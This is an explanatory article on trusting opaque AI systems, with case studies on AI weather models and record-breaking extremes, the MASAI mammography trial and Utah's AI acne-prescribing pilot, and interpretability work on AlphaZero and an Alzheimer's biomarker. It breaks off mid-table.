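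In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) built its AI ensemble by further training GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, on NOAA's own recent analyses. Norway's weather service has a regional model, Bris, with a grid spacing of 2.5 km over the Nordic countries. Bris makes a ten-day forecast in two to three minutes on a single graphics processor, according to *Beyond Resolution* (2025).

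### How accurate they are

Learned models now have better average scores than physical models. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat HRES, ECMWF's best single physical forecast, on 90% of 1,380 targets. GenCast, an ensemble model from the same company, beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 targets.

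Researchers often score ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far the spread of forecasts lies from what happened. Lower scores are better, and a single forecast's score is the size of its error. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, computed the CRPS for temperatures over land in 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 scored 25% better than ECMWF's physical ensemble, and GenCast scored 17% better. A standard statistical adjustment improved the physical ensemble's score by 14%, so part of that lead reflects errors that are easy to correct.

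The services report similar gains. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) found that AIFS reduces wave-height errors by about 10% compared with ECMWF's physical wave model, equivalent to roughly an extra day of warning. The American AI ensemble stays useful for 18 to 24 hours longer than the physical one, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). But the first version of AIGFS worsened forecasts of tropical cyclones' strength while improving forecasts of their tracks, according to WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*.

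### Why a good record might be enough

The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek set out computational reliabilism in 2018 in response to the worry that nobody can follow a large computer simulation. On this view, trusting a simulation requires evidence that its process is reliable, even if nobody can follow that process. They named four sources of such evidence: tests of the program and its output, agreement between results when modellers vary the model, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

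Weather forecasting has an unusually good record of predictions checked against results. AIFS runs four times a day (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024, *AIFS*), or about 1,460 times a year, and each forecast can be checked within days against measurements from around the world. The check is a fair test because forecasts don't affect the weather. A weather service can also run its physical and AI models on the same day's weather and compare their accuracy.

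Requiring insight into how a forecast is produced might also rule out physical forecasts. Doboszewski and Elder quote the philosopher Eric Winsberg, who calls climate models partly opaque even to the people who make them, because modellers don't always know which features account for a success or a failure. Physical weather models are closely related to climate models. Their advantage over AI models is that physicists have good reason to expect the equations of motion to hold in weather that nobody has recorded yet, but no comparable reason to expect this of a rule that a network has fitted to past weather.

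Reliabilism runs into what philosophers call the generality problem. A track record belongs to a type of case, and every forecast belongs to many types. On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London exceeded its highest value from 1979 to 2017. A three-day forecast for that afternoon was one of millions of three-day temperature forecasts, which have an excellent track record, but also one of a handful of forecasts of record heat in London. Doboszewski and Elder allow for this by calling a tool reliable only under a specified range of conditions, but it is hard to know where that range ends for a learned weather model.

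### Training without the strongest cyclones

Sun and colleagues ran an experiment to find the limit. They measured the strength of a tropical cyclone by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. From FourCastNet's training data for 1979 to 2015, they removed every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, defined as those below 970 hPa.

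The control version forecast these storms about as well as a version trained on everything, though both somewhat underestimated their strength. The version trained without strong cyclones forecast that a storm would deepen at first, but the deepening slowed sharply near 988 hPa and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. If a forecast began when the storm was already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken.

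For Hurricane Lee in 2023, every run of this version predicted that the storm would weaken from the start and then slowly regain strength. A forecaster relying on these runs would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm, and the close agreement among them would have been falsely reassuring. The usual scores did not reveal the problem either, because all three versions did equally well on global weather and on weaker cyclones.

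Forecasts were better when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only one ocean from the training data. A version trained without strong western Pacific storms still predicted that storms there would intensify, and it matched the full model on 3 of 13 storms. Training on cyclones in other oceans had apparently helped. Deep storms outside the tropics, which remained in every version's training data, did not help in the same way, probably because they draw their energy from a different source.

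The result comes from FourCastNet, an early model, and covers only one type of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues expected it to hold for other models, since nearly all of them learn in the same way, but did not test any.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison using real records in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They took the highest and lowest values in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017 for each calendar month and each square of a global grid, and counted every time the weather over land passed one of these values in 2020. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from the same events.

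Across all weather in 2020, the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly had smaller errors than the physics-based model HRES. But for record-breaking weather, HRES did better at almost every lead time, especially in the first few days. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling near the most extreme value in the training data. The results for 2018 were similar.

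All three AI models produce a single forecast, which complicates the comparison. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38°C or 42°C, and the record is 41°C. A model trained to minimise squared error will forecast the average, 40°C, so it will never forecast a record here and will be two degrees too low whenever one occurs, even if its estimate of the odds is exactly right. A single physical run follows one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes give 42°C. Testing only on days when records fell therefore favours the physical run. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and added tests that counted false alarms. HRES also performed better on these. They suspected that AI ensembles would struggle with records too.

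In October 2026 two studies tested this, and the ensembles did much better than Zhang and colleagues had expected. In the example above, an ensemble can report a 50% chance of a record. Wessel and colleagues found that 39 to 45% of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physical ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21% for GenCast. For London on 19 July, every forecast in the physical ensemble was still too cool 12 hours ahead. Statistically adjusting the physical ensemble cut its misses to between 9 and 16% but made it predict records too often, and the AI models still gave better probabilities.

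*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with the physical one and covered cold and wind as well as heat. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18 to 34% better than the physical one for heat and 34 to 41% better for cold, on a version of CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the record. For wind, three of the AI ensembles did better and the fourth, a small version of GenCast, did 29% worse.

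About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in forecasting record heat came from assigning lower probabilities to records that did not occur. This is useful because false alarms waste money and attention. But when heat records were broken, its forecasts were about 3% worse than the physical ensemble's. Van Velthoven and colleagues had only 28 cases of the most extreme heat, too few to support firm conclusions.

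Which events count as records also depends on the dataset. ERA5 contains 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 and ECMWF's operational analyses contain 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Wessel and colleagues found that the AI models lost much of their lead when forecasts were judged against ERA5. They therefore checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, and the AI models were ahead again. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than every AI forecast, while 62 to 63% were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble. When Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the comparison of single forecasts, changing the reference data reversed the ranking for temperature, but HRES stayed ahead for the strength of record winds.

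Physical models' lead on record heat and cold therefore looks much less secure than it did in April, though there is still a good case for them on wind. Messori and colleagues, whose review of 73 papers appeared in November, still favour physical models for records and for the peak strength of storms. But they left out preprints, and almost all the tests they found on records used models that produce a single forecast.

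A local record is also an easier test than the one Sun and colleagues set. In 2024 Dubai had about twice as much rain as the regional maximum in the training data, and GraphCast and AIFS forecast it up to eight days ahead. Messori and colleagues report that this was likely because similar storms had occurred in other parts of the world. So new results on local records don't show that a model could forecast a kind of storm entirely missing from its training data. Wessel and colleagues recommend more experiments that remove extremes from the training data and retrain the model.

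### Whether the models have learned physics

If a model had learned the physical relations that govern the atmosphere, there would be more reason to trust it in unfamiliar weather. Sun and colleagues checked one such relation. In a cyclone, above the layer of air that drags on the surface, the inward push of pressure should roughly balance the outward effects of rotation:

g × (slope of the pressure surface) = V²/r + fV

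Here g is gravitational acceleration, V is the wind speed around the centre, r is the distance from the centre, and f depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. The storms in ERA5 satisfy this balance, but FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 km of the centre. The version trained on all the data did no better on this test than the one trained without strong cyclones, yet it still forecast Category 5 storms fairly well. Those forecasts seem to have depended more on having strong storms in the training data than on reproducing the balance.

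Other tests are more encouraging. Sun and colleagues cite work by Hakim and Masanam, who gave AI models small, local disturbances unlike any pattern in the training data. The models predicted how the atmosphere would respond, which they could hardly have done by matching past weather maps. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested whether tropical cyclone forecasts get the relationship between strong winds and low pressure right. Forecasts from GenCast and WeatherNext 2 do, after allowing for winds that are too weak. This is notable for WeatherNext 2 because its training scored each variable separately. WeatherNext 2 also predicted the positions of about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025 better than the physical ensemble did.

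A forecast can also be right for a reason that will not always hold. In December 2022 a cold front crossed the American High Plains, and the temperature in one place fell by 13.8°C in ten seconds. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing better than physical models, which moved it too slowly, but the AI models blurred the sudden drop in temperature. Schumacher and colleagues, whose work Messori and colleagues describe, suspect that the AI models moved the front at the speed typical of past fronts. If so, they would do worse on a front that moved more slowly than usual.

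### What forecasters keep in place

When a physical model predicts a surprising storm, a modeller can switch off one process, such as the heat that condensing water releases, and see whether the storm still forms. A neural network has no separate part for condensation that a modeller could switch off. Researchers can change the network's starting data, as Hakim and Masanam did, but this gives a forecaster who must issue a warning that night little more than additional forecasts.

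The main safeguard is the physical model, which ECMWF and NOAA both run alongside the AI models and are still improving. It comes close to the independent check that Doboszewski and Elder ask for, but AIFS and ECMWF's physical model both start from the same ECMWF analysis, so an error in that analysis affects both. A second AI model would be a weaker check, because Zhang and colleagues found that AI models tend to go wrong on the same events.

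Weather services also combine AI and physical models. According to ForecastWatch, early tests of HGEFS showed that it consistently beat both the AI ensemble and the physical ensemble it combines. Canadian researchers steered a physical model towards GraphCast's large-scale weather pattern, which improved the physical model's forecasts and kept the fine detail that GraphCast lacks. Most weather centres then adjust the output statistically, and meteorologists apply their own judgement before issuing a forecast. Messori and colleagues want researchers to report scores for record-breaking events separately, so that readers can see failures like the one with Hurricane Lee even when the average score is good.

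The physical model is expensive to keep. The American AI ensemble needs only 9% of the computing power of the physical one, so the physical ensemble uses more than nine-tenths of the computing behind HGEFS, which combines the two. Zhang and colleagues urge governments to keep funding both kinds of model. For now, a service that switched off its physical system would also lose the analysis that its AI forecasts start from.

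## Breast cancer screening and AI prescriptions

A breast cancer that radiologists overlook may not be discovered for two years, whereas a weather service learns within days whether its forecast was right. Researchers in Sweden therefore ran a randomised trial, MASAI, of an AI system that reads mammograms. The trial gives good evidence that the system helps radiologists find more cancers, although nobody can state the rule it uses to score an image. Doctors have long accepted drugs on this kind of evidence. But AI systems that read medical images carry an extra risk, because they can get the right answer by recognising something other than the disease.

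### How the MASAI trial worked

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Two readers find more cancers than one, but many countries have too few breast radiologists. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely replace some of the second readings.

The trial ran within Sweden's national screening programme from April 2021 to December 2022 and included 105,934 women. Once a woman's mammogram was in the image archive, a random number generator assigned it to either AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The women and the staff who took the images did not know who was in which group, but the radiologists did. Only 172 women opted out.

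The AI system was Transpara, a commercial neural network. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. Some of these were older mammograms in which radiologists had overlooked a visible cancer.

Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Transpara also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or more. Radiologists saw the score from the start, but under the protocol they were supposed to read the images before switching on the marks.

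Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for further tests. Under the protocol, they were to recall the roughly 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of this group. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial tested radiologists working with Transpara and cannot show how well Transpara would do alone.

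### What the trial found

The final results, published in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), cover interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The table combines these figures with those of Hernström and colleagues.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
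|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers from 44% fewer readings, and raised almost the same number of false alarms.

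The result on interval cancers is less clear. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "Fewer missed cancer cases", and the interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could explain the difference. An expert panel writing in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also calls the fall nonsignificant. The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded, which may be enough for a programme that is short of radiologists.

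The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers would presumably have turned up at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Finding a harmless cancer raises sensitivity but leads to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues' breakdown is fairly reassuring. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and each group had three low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, a type that adds to overdiagnosis. The next round of screening should show whether finding cancers earlier leads to fewer advanced ones.

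### Evidence before explanation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine often does without the explanations people demand from medical AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Psychiatrists have used lithium for bipolar disorder since 1949 and still do not know exactly why it helps. Doctors had reason to use both drugs because patients got better.

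London also points out that medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment with a good explanation can still fail. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in a trial published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo.

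London therefore wants evidence that an AI system is accurate and helps patients before he asks for an explanation. This is close to computational reliabilism, but a randomised trial is better evidence than a record of correct answers because the control group shows what would have happened without the system. The MASAI trial comes close to meeting London's standard. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, counts breast screening among the uses with the strongest evidence of benefit.

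London would also limit a system to the task researchers have tested it on. In MASAI, one manufacturer's machines took all the images, and 16 radiologists at a single unit read them with one version of Transpara. Aspirin is the same drug in every hospital, but a network's output depends on how a hospital takes its images, and the company may replace the network with a new version. A hospital has to test the system again after such changes because people don't know what the network responds to and so can't judge which changes matter.

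### Shortcuts in medical images

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues showed how a good test score can mislead. They trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospitals. They measured how often it rated a random patient with pneumonia as more likely to have the disease than a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect network 1. The network scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals but only 0.82 on X-rays from elsewhere.

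About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, so a network could do well just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that a program given only each X-ray's hospital would have scored 0.86. A network they trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right.

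Testing the network at another hospital exposed the fault without any explanation, as London could point out, but a shortcut sometimes passes every test on past data. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a project from the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk. This was true in the data, because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. The researchers noticed the problem because this model consisted of rules that people could read. They had a more accurate neural network, but decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same rule or others like it. A randomised trial could also have revealed the problem, but only by harming patients.

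A shortcut may also rely on something that doctors cannot see. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on Zech's measure for X-rays, and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists cannot do this, and the researchers could not find out how the networks did it. They tested breast density as an explanation, for example, but it predicted race with a score of only 0.61. The networks could still predict race after the researchers had filtered out so much detail that people could no longer recognise the images as X-rays.

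This does not prove that a network trained to find disease uses race. But it could use race without a supervising doctor noticing, and some evidence suggests that this causes harm. In 2021 Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that chest X-ray networks were more likely to label ill patients as healthy if the patients were Black. In 2024 Yuzhe Yang and colleagues found that the networks that encoded the most demographic information tended to have the largest gaps in accuracy between groups. Correcting the networks narrowed these gaps on data like the training data, but often not on data from other hospitals.

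MASAI does not show whether Transpara has this problem, because the trial did not record race or ethnicity. Up to 35% of the women it targeted had an immigrant background, so a severe failure among them would probably have lowered the overall result, but a mild one could have gone unnoticed. A failure on one type of cancer could also have gone unnoticed. Screening found fewer invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, in the AI group than in the control group (31 compared with 40), but the numbers are too small to rule out chance.

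### Heat maps

Caruana's readable rules gave a warning, and developers have tried to get the same kind of warning from neural networks. For images, they usually use a heat map, a post-hoc explanation that colours the areas that most affected the output.

A common version, Grad-CAM, uses one of the network's later layers. This layer produces a set of coarse grids, A₁, A₂ and so on, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern appears. The program calculates how much the score for, say, pneumonia would rise if the values in a grid rose slightly, and averages this over the grid to get a weight a. It then adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values:

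heat at a point = max(0, a₁A₁ + a₂A₂ + …)

Finally, it stretches the result to the size of the X-ray and colours it, usually with red for the highest values.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam criticised such methods in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). Their main objection is that a heat map shows where the network found something important but not what it found. A red patch over part of a lung might mean that the network responded to fluid in the lung, the outline of the heart or a scanner artefact. Doctors tend to assume that it responded to what they would have looked for, so the map can make them more confident without good reason. Ghassemi and colleagues concluded that doctors should not rely on these explanations for individual patients, and that thorough testing is a better safeguard.

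Knowing where to look can still be useful. In one MASAI case, Transpara circled a small mass with spiky edges, which turned out to be a 5-millimetre invasive cancer. A radiologist could examine the mass without knowing what Transpara had responded to. But if Transpara had circled tissue that looked normal, the radiologist could not have told from the mark whether it was a false alarm or a cancer too subtle to see.

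Later studies mostly support the criticism. In 2022 Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared how well seven heat-map methods and radiologists located ten kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven did worse than the radiologists, especially on small or irregular abnormalities. Poor localisation might mean that the network relied on the wrong part of the image, or that the map was inaccurate about which part it used. Researchers who examine a network's internal workings try to find out what it detected as well as where.

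In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps help doctors catch a faulty AI system. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients from short case histories and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A good AI system raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The researchers also built deliberately biased systems, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps, but that difference could be due to chance. Even when a heat map highlighted something irrelevant, many clinicians did not recognize that the AI was faulty.

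AI suggestions also influence specialists. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. The MASAI trial deliberately used this kind of influence, showing radiologists the risk score so that they would be more alert with high-risk images and less quick to recall women with low-risk ones. The trial's results suggest that this worked on balance, but a radiologist who has seen the score is not a fully independent check on it.

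Heat maps are more useful to researchers who look at many of them. Zech and colleagues' maps highlighted the corners of X-rays, where the metal markers are. This helped explain how a network could recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Ghassemi and colleagues accept this use of heat maps.

### An AI that prescribes acne treatments

A radiologist made every decision in MASAI, but an AI system in Utah now makes some decisions itself. On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its app, Nolla Derm, prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients complete a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the app scores the severity of their acne. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the app treats only mild to moderate acne, with creams and other topical drugs, and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor.

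Physician review loosens in three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes from the company's own account:

| Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

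To move to the next stage, the AI must agree with physicians in 95% of cases, no patient may have a serious adverse event, and the state must approve in writing. (KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* gives the second group as about 500 further patients.)

Utah's contract with Nolla for the pilot, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service. It bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service and states that Utah does not endorse the technology. Before signing such a contract, the state consults outside reviewers and tries to make the product fail, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*.

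### What the reviews can detect

The first 100 cases should reveal common mistakes. If the AI makes a particular mistake in one case in 20, there is less than a 1% chance that 100 cases will contain no example of it. Rarer mistakes are a different matter. Suppose the AI mistakes some other rash for acne once in every 200 cases. If the cases are independent, the chance that 100 of them contain no such mistake is:

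(199/200)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

The physicians would have a 61% chance of finishing the first stage without a single example to catch. That chance falls to 8% by the 500th patient, but in the second stage the patient already has the prescription when the physician looks at it. A delay of up to a week is probably acceptable for a mild acne cream.

In the third stage, physicians would miss most of these mistakes. If Nolla Derm issued 1,000 prescriptions a month, about five would contain the mistake. Each would have a one in ten chance of being in the sample, so the chance that physicians would review none of the five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Over three months, the chance of reviewing none falls to 21%. Reviewing every side effect would help with mistakes that patients notice, but not with a cream that does nothing for a condition nobody has recognised.

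These figures assume that physicians recognise every mistake they see. If they recognised only half, the chance of catching none in the first 100 cases would rise from 61% to 78%. A second physician helps less if both work from the same photographs and patient's answers. For example, if a patient forgot to mention a pregnancy, neither physician would know that some acne drugs were unsuitable for her.

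The 95% agreement target does little to catch rare mistakes, because an AI that was wrong once in 200 cases could still agree with physicians 99.5% of the time. Agreement also does not show that patients get better. In a letter about an earlier Utah pilot, the American College of Physicians similarly wrote that agreement rates alone do not establish that a tool is safe to use independently. In MASAI, biopsies and two years of follow-up showed whether readings of the scans had been right. Nolla's patients have weekly check-ins, but the first stage can end after four weeks, and topical acne treatments often take two or three months to work. The staged plan also has no control group, so it cannot show whether patients do better than they would with a doctor or an over-the-counter cream.

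Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had already tested the system on more than 10,000 cases. A mistake that occurs once in 200 cases should have appeared about 50 times in those tests, if the cases resembled Utah's patients and somebody knew the right answers. If so, the first 100 patients are mainly useful for revealing problems that arise only in real use, such as badly lit photographs or questions that people misunderstand.

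The same staged approach is riskier with stronger drugs. The earlier pilot, which began in January with Doctronic, lets AI renew prescriptions for 191 drugs, including psychiatric medications, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that each renewal needs a clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that going ahead without consulting the board could put patients at risk. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The first 250 are more than Nolla's 100, but if each patient renewed one drug, they would average only 1.3 cases per drug.

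## Learning from a model: chess concepts and a marker for Alzheimer's disease

Some interpretability researchers try to go beyond heat maps and teach people what a network has learned. In 2025 researchers used the internal activity of a chess system to teach new ideas to grandmasters. In January 2026 the companies Goodfire and Prima Mente reported how a model detects Alzheimer's disease from blood. When such work succeeds, people can test the idea itself instead of relying on the model it came from. But both studies were small, with four people tested in the chess study and 25 in the Alzheimer's study.

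### Concepts as directions

AlphaZero, built by Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates who is winning in a position and which moves are promising, and a search program uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts had appeared in the network during training, although it had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked in AlphaZero for concepts that people lacked.

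Each layer of the network turns a position into a list of numbers z, one for each unit. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as another list of the same length, v, which gives every position a score:

score = v · z = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + vₙzₙ

One layer in the study has 16,384 units, but suppose a layer has only three and v is (0, 2, −1). A position with activity (5, 3, 1) scores 5, and one with activity (7, 1, 2) scores 0, so the concept is more strongly present in the first. The vector v is a direction, and the score measures how far the activity extends along it.

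To find v without deciding in advance what to look for, the researchers used AlphaZero's own choices. From any position, the search settles on one line of play and rejects others. They looked for a v that scores each position in the chosen line at least as high as the corresponding position in a rejected line:

v · z(chosen, step t) ≥ v · z(rejected, step t), for every t

Many lists satisfy this, including a useless list of zeros, so the researchers took the one with the smallest total |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|. This makes most entries zero and keeps the concept simple. They reasoned that AlphaZero prefers a line because it contains more of something, such as active pieces. When AlphaZero instead prefers a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them might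 be arbitrary.

### Filtering the candidates

This procedure produces many candidates, and some are familiar ideas or apply to only one position. To find advanced ones, Schut and colleagues started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 points higher on the Elo scale of playing strength, so it would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker one.

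They then tested whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on fewer than 20% of positions illustrating the concept. This requirement alone eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They trained the student on some of the remaining example positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples taught it as much about the concept as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training would have.

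The last filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activity on AlphaZero's games and on grandmasters' games, and measured how well each set of activity could reconstruct v. They kept a concept only if the activity from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed v better, which removed another 27.1%. This measures what people know only indirectly, because grandmasters may understand an idea that rarely appears in their games.

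### Four grandmasters

All four grandmasters in the study held or had held world championship titles. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words or told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

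| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Those figures would make luck a very unlikely explanation, but the standard error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, it should be at least 0.32, based on their published counts. A cruder calculation also gives reason for caution. If the teaching had no effect, and each of the ten scores that changed was equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would rise about 5% of the time.

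Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from learning the concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might just start looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think grandmasters are less susceptible because they already search for unobvious ideas. A control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then took the same test could have settled the matter. The study included a comparison of this kind only for the student networks. Each grandmaster also saw different concepts, so the study cannot show that any one concept can be taught to several people.

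The individual puzzles are more convincing than the totals. In one, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the Black king, which justifies a detour that otherwise looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better game. Without the pawn's advance, White would be losing. Any strong player can follow this explanation and check it on a board.

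It is harder to say what that puzzle has in common with the others for the same concept. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting weaknesses while improving the placement of pieces, but say this may not capture it fully. The grandmaster who studied it went from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4, and may have learned to use an idea that nobody can yet state. Other researchers cannot repeat the study exactly, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, but they could try the method on Lc0, an open-source system based on AlphaZero.

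### A marker for Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Some fragments carry methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, on human DNA sequences and these tags. The company then used Pleiades to build a classifier for Alzheimer's disease from the blood of 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* explains how the companies investigated what the classifier relies on.

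They began with probes, which are small models trained to read one known property from a network's activity. The probes recovered a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but recovered where it came from in the genome less accurately. A probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it.

To find out what the classifier used, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the classifier's activity from many features, only a few of which are active at once. They calculated how strongly each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

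This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length. Mengaldo (2024) argues in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* that such disagreements between a model and experts can lead to new research. They are useful only if somebody can test them without the model, as the companies did next.

They built an interpretable model, a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome gave 2,478 possible inputs. The researchers ran a selection procedure on 100 random resamplings of the training patients and kept the 11 inputs selected at least 90 times. They built similar models from methylation and from estimates of which cells the DNA came from, and tested all the models on 25 people from a separate study. The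 scores are on the same scale as those of the pneumonia networks, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Inputs | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
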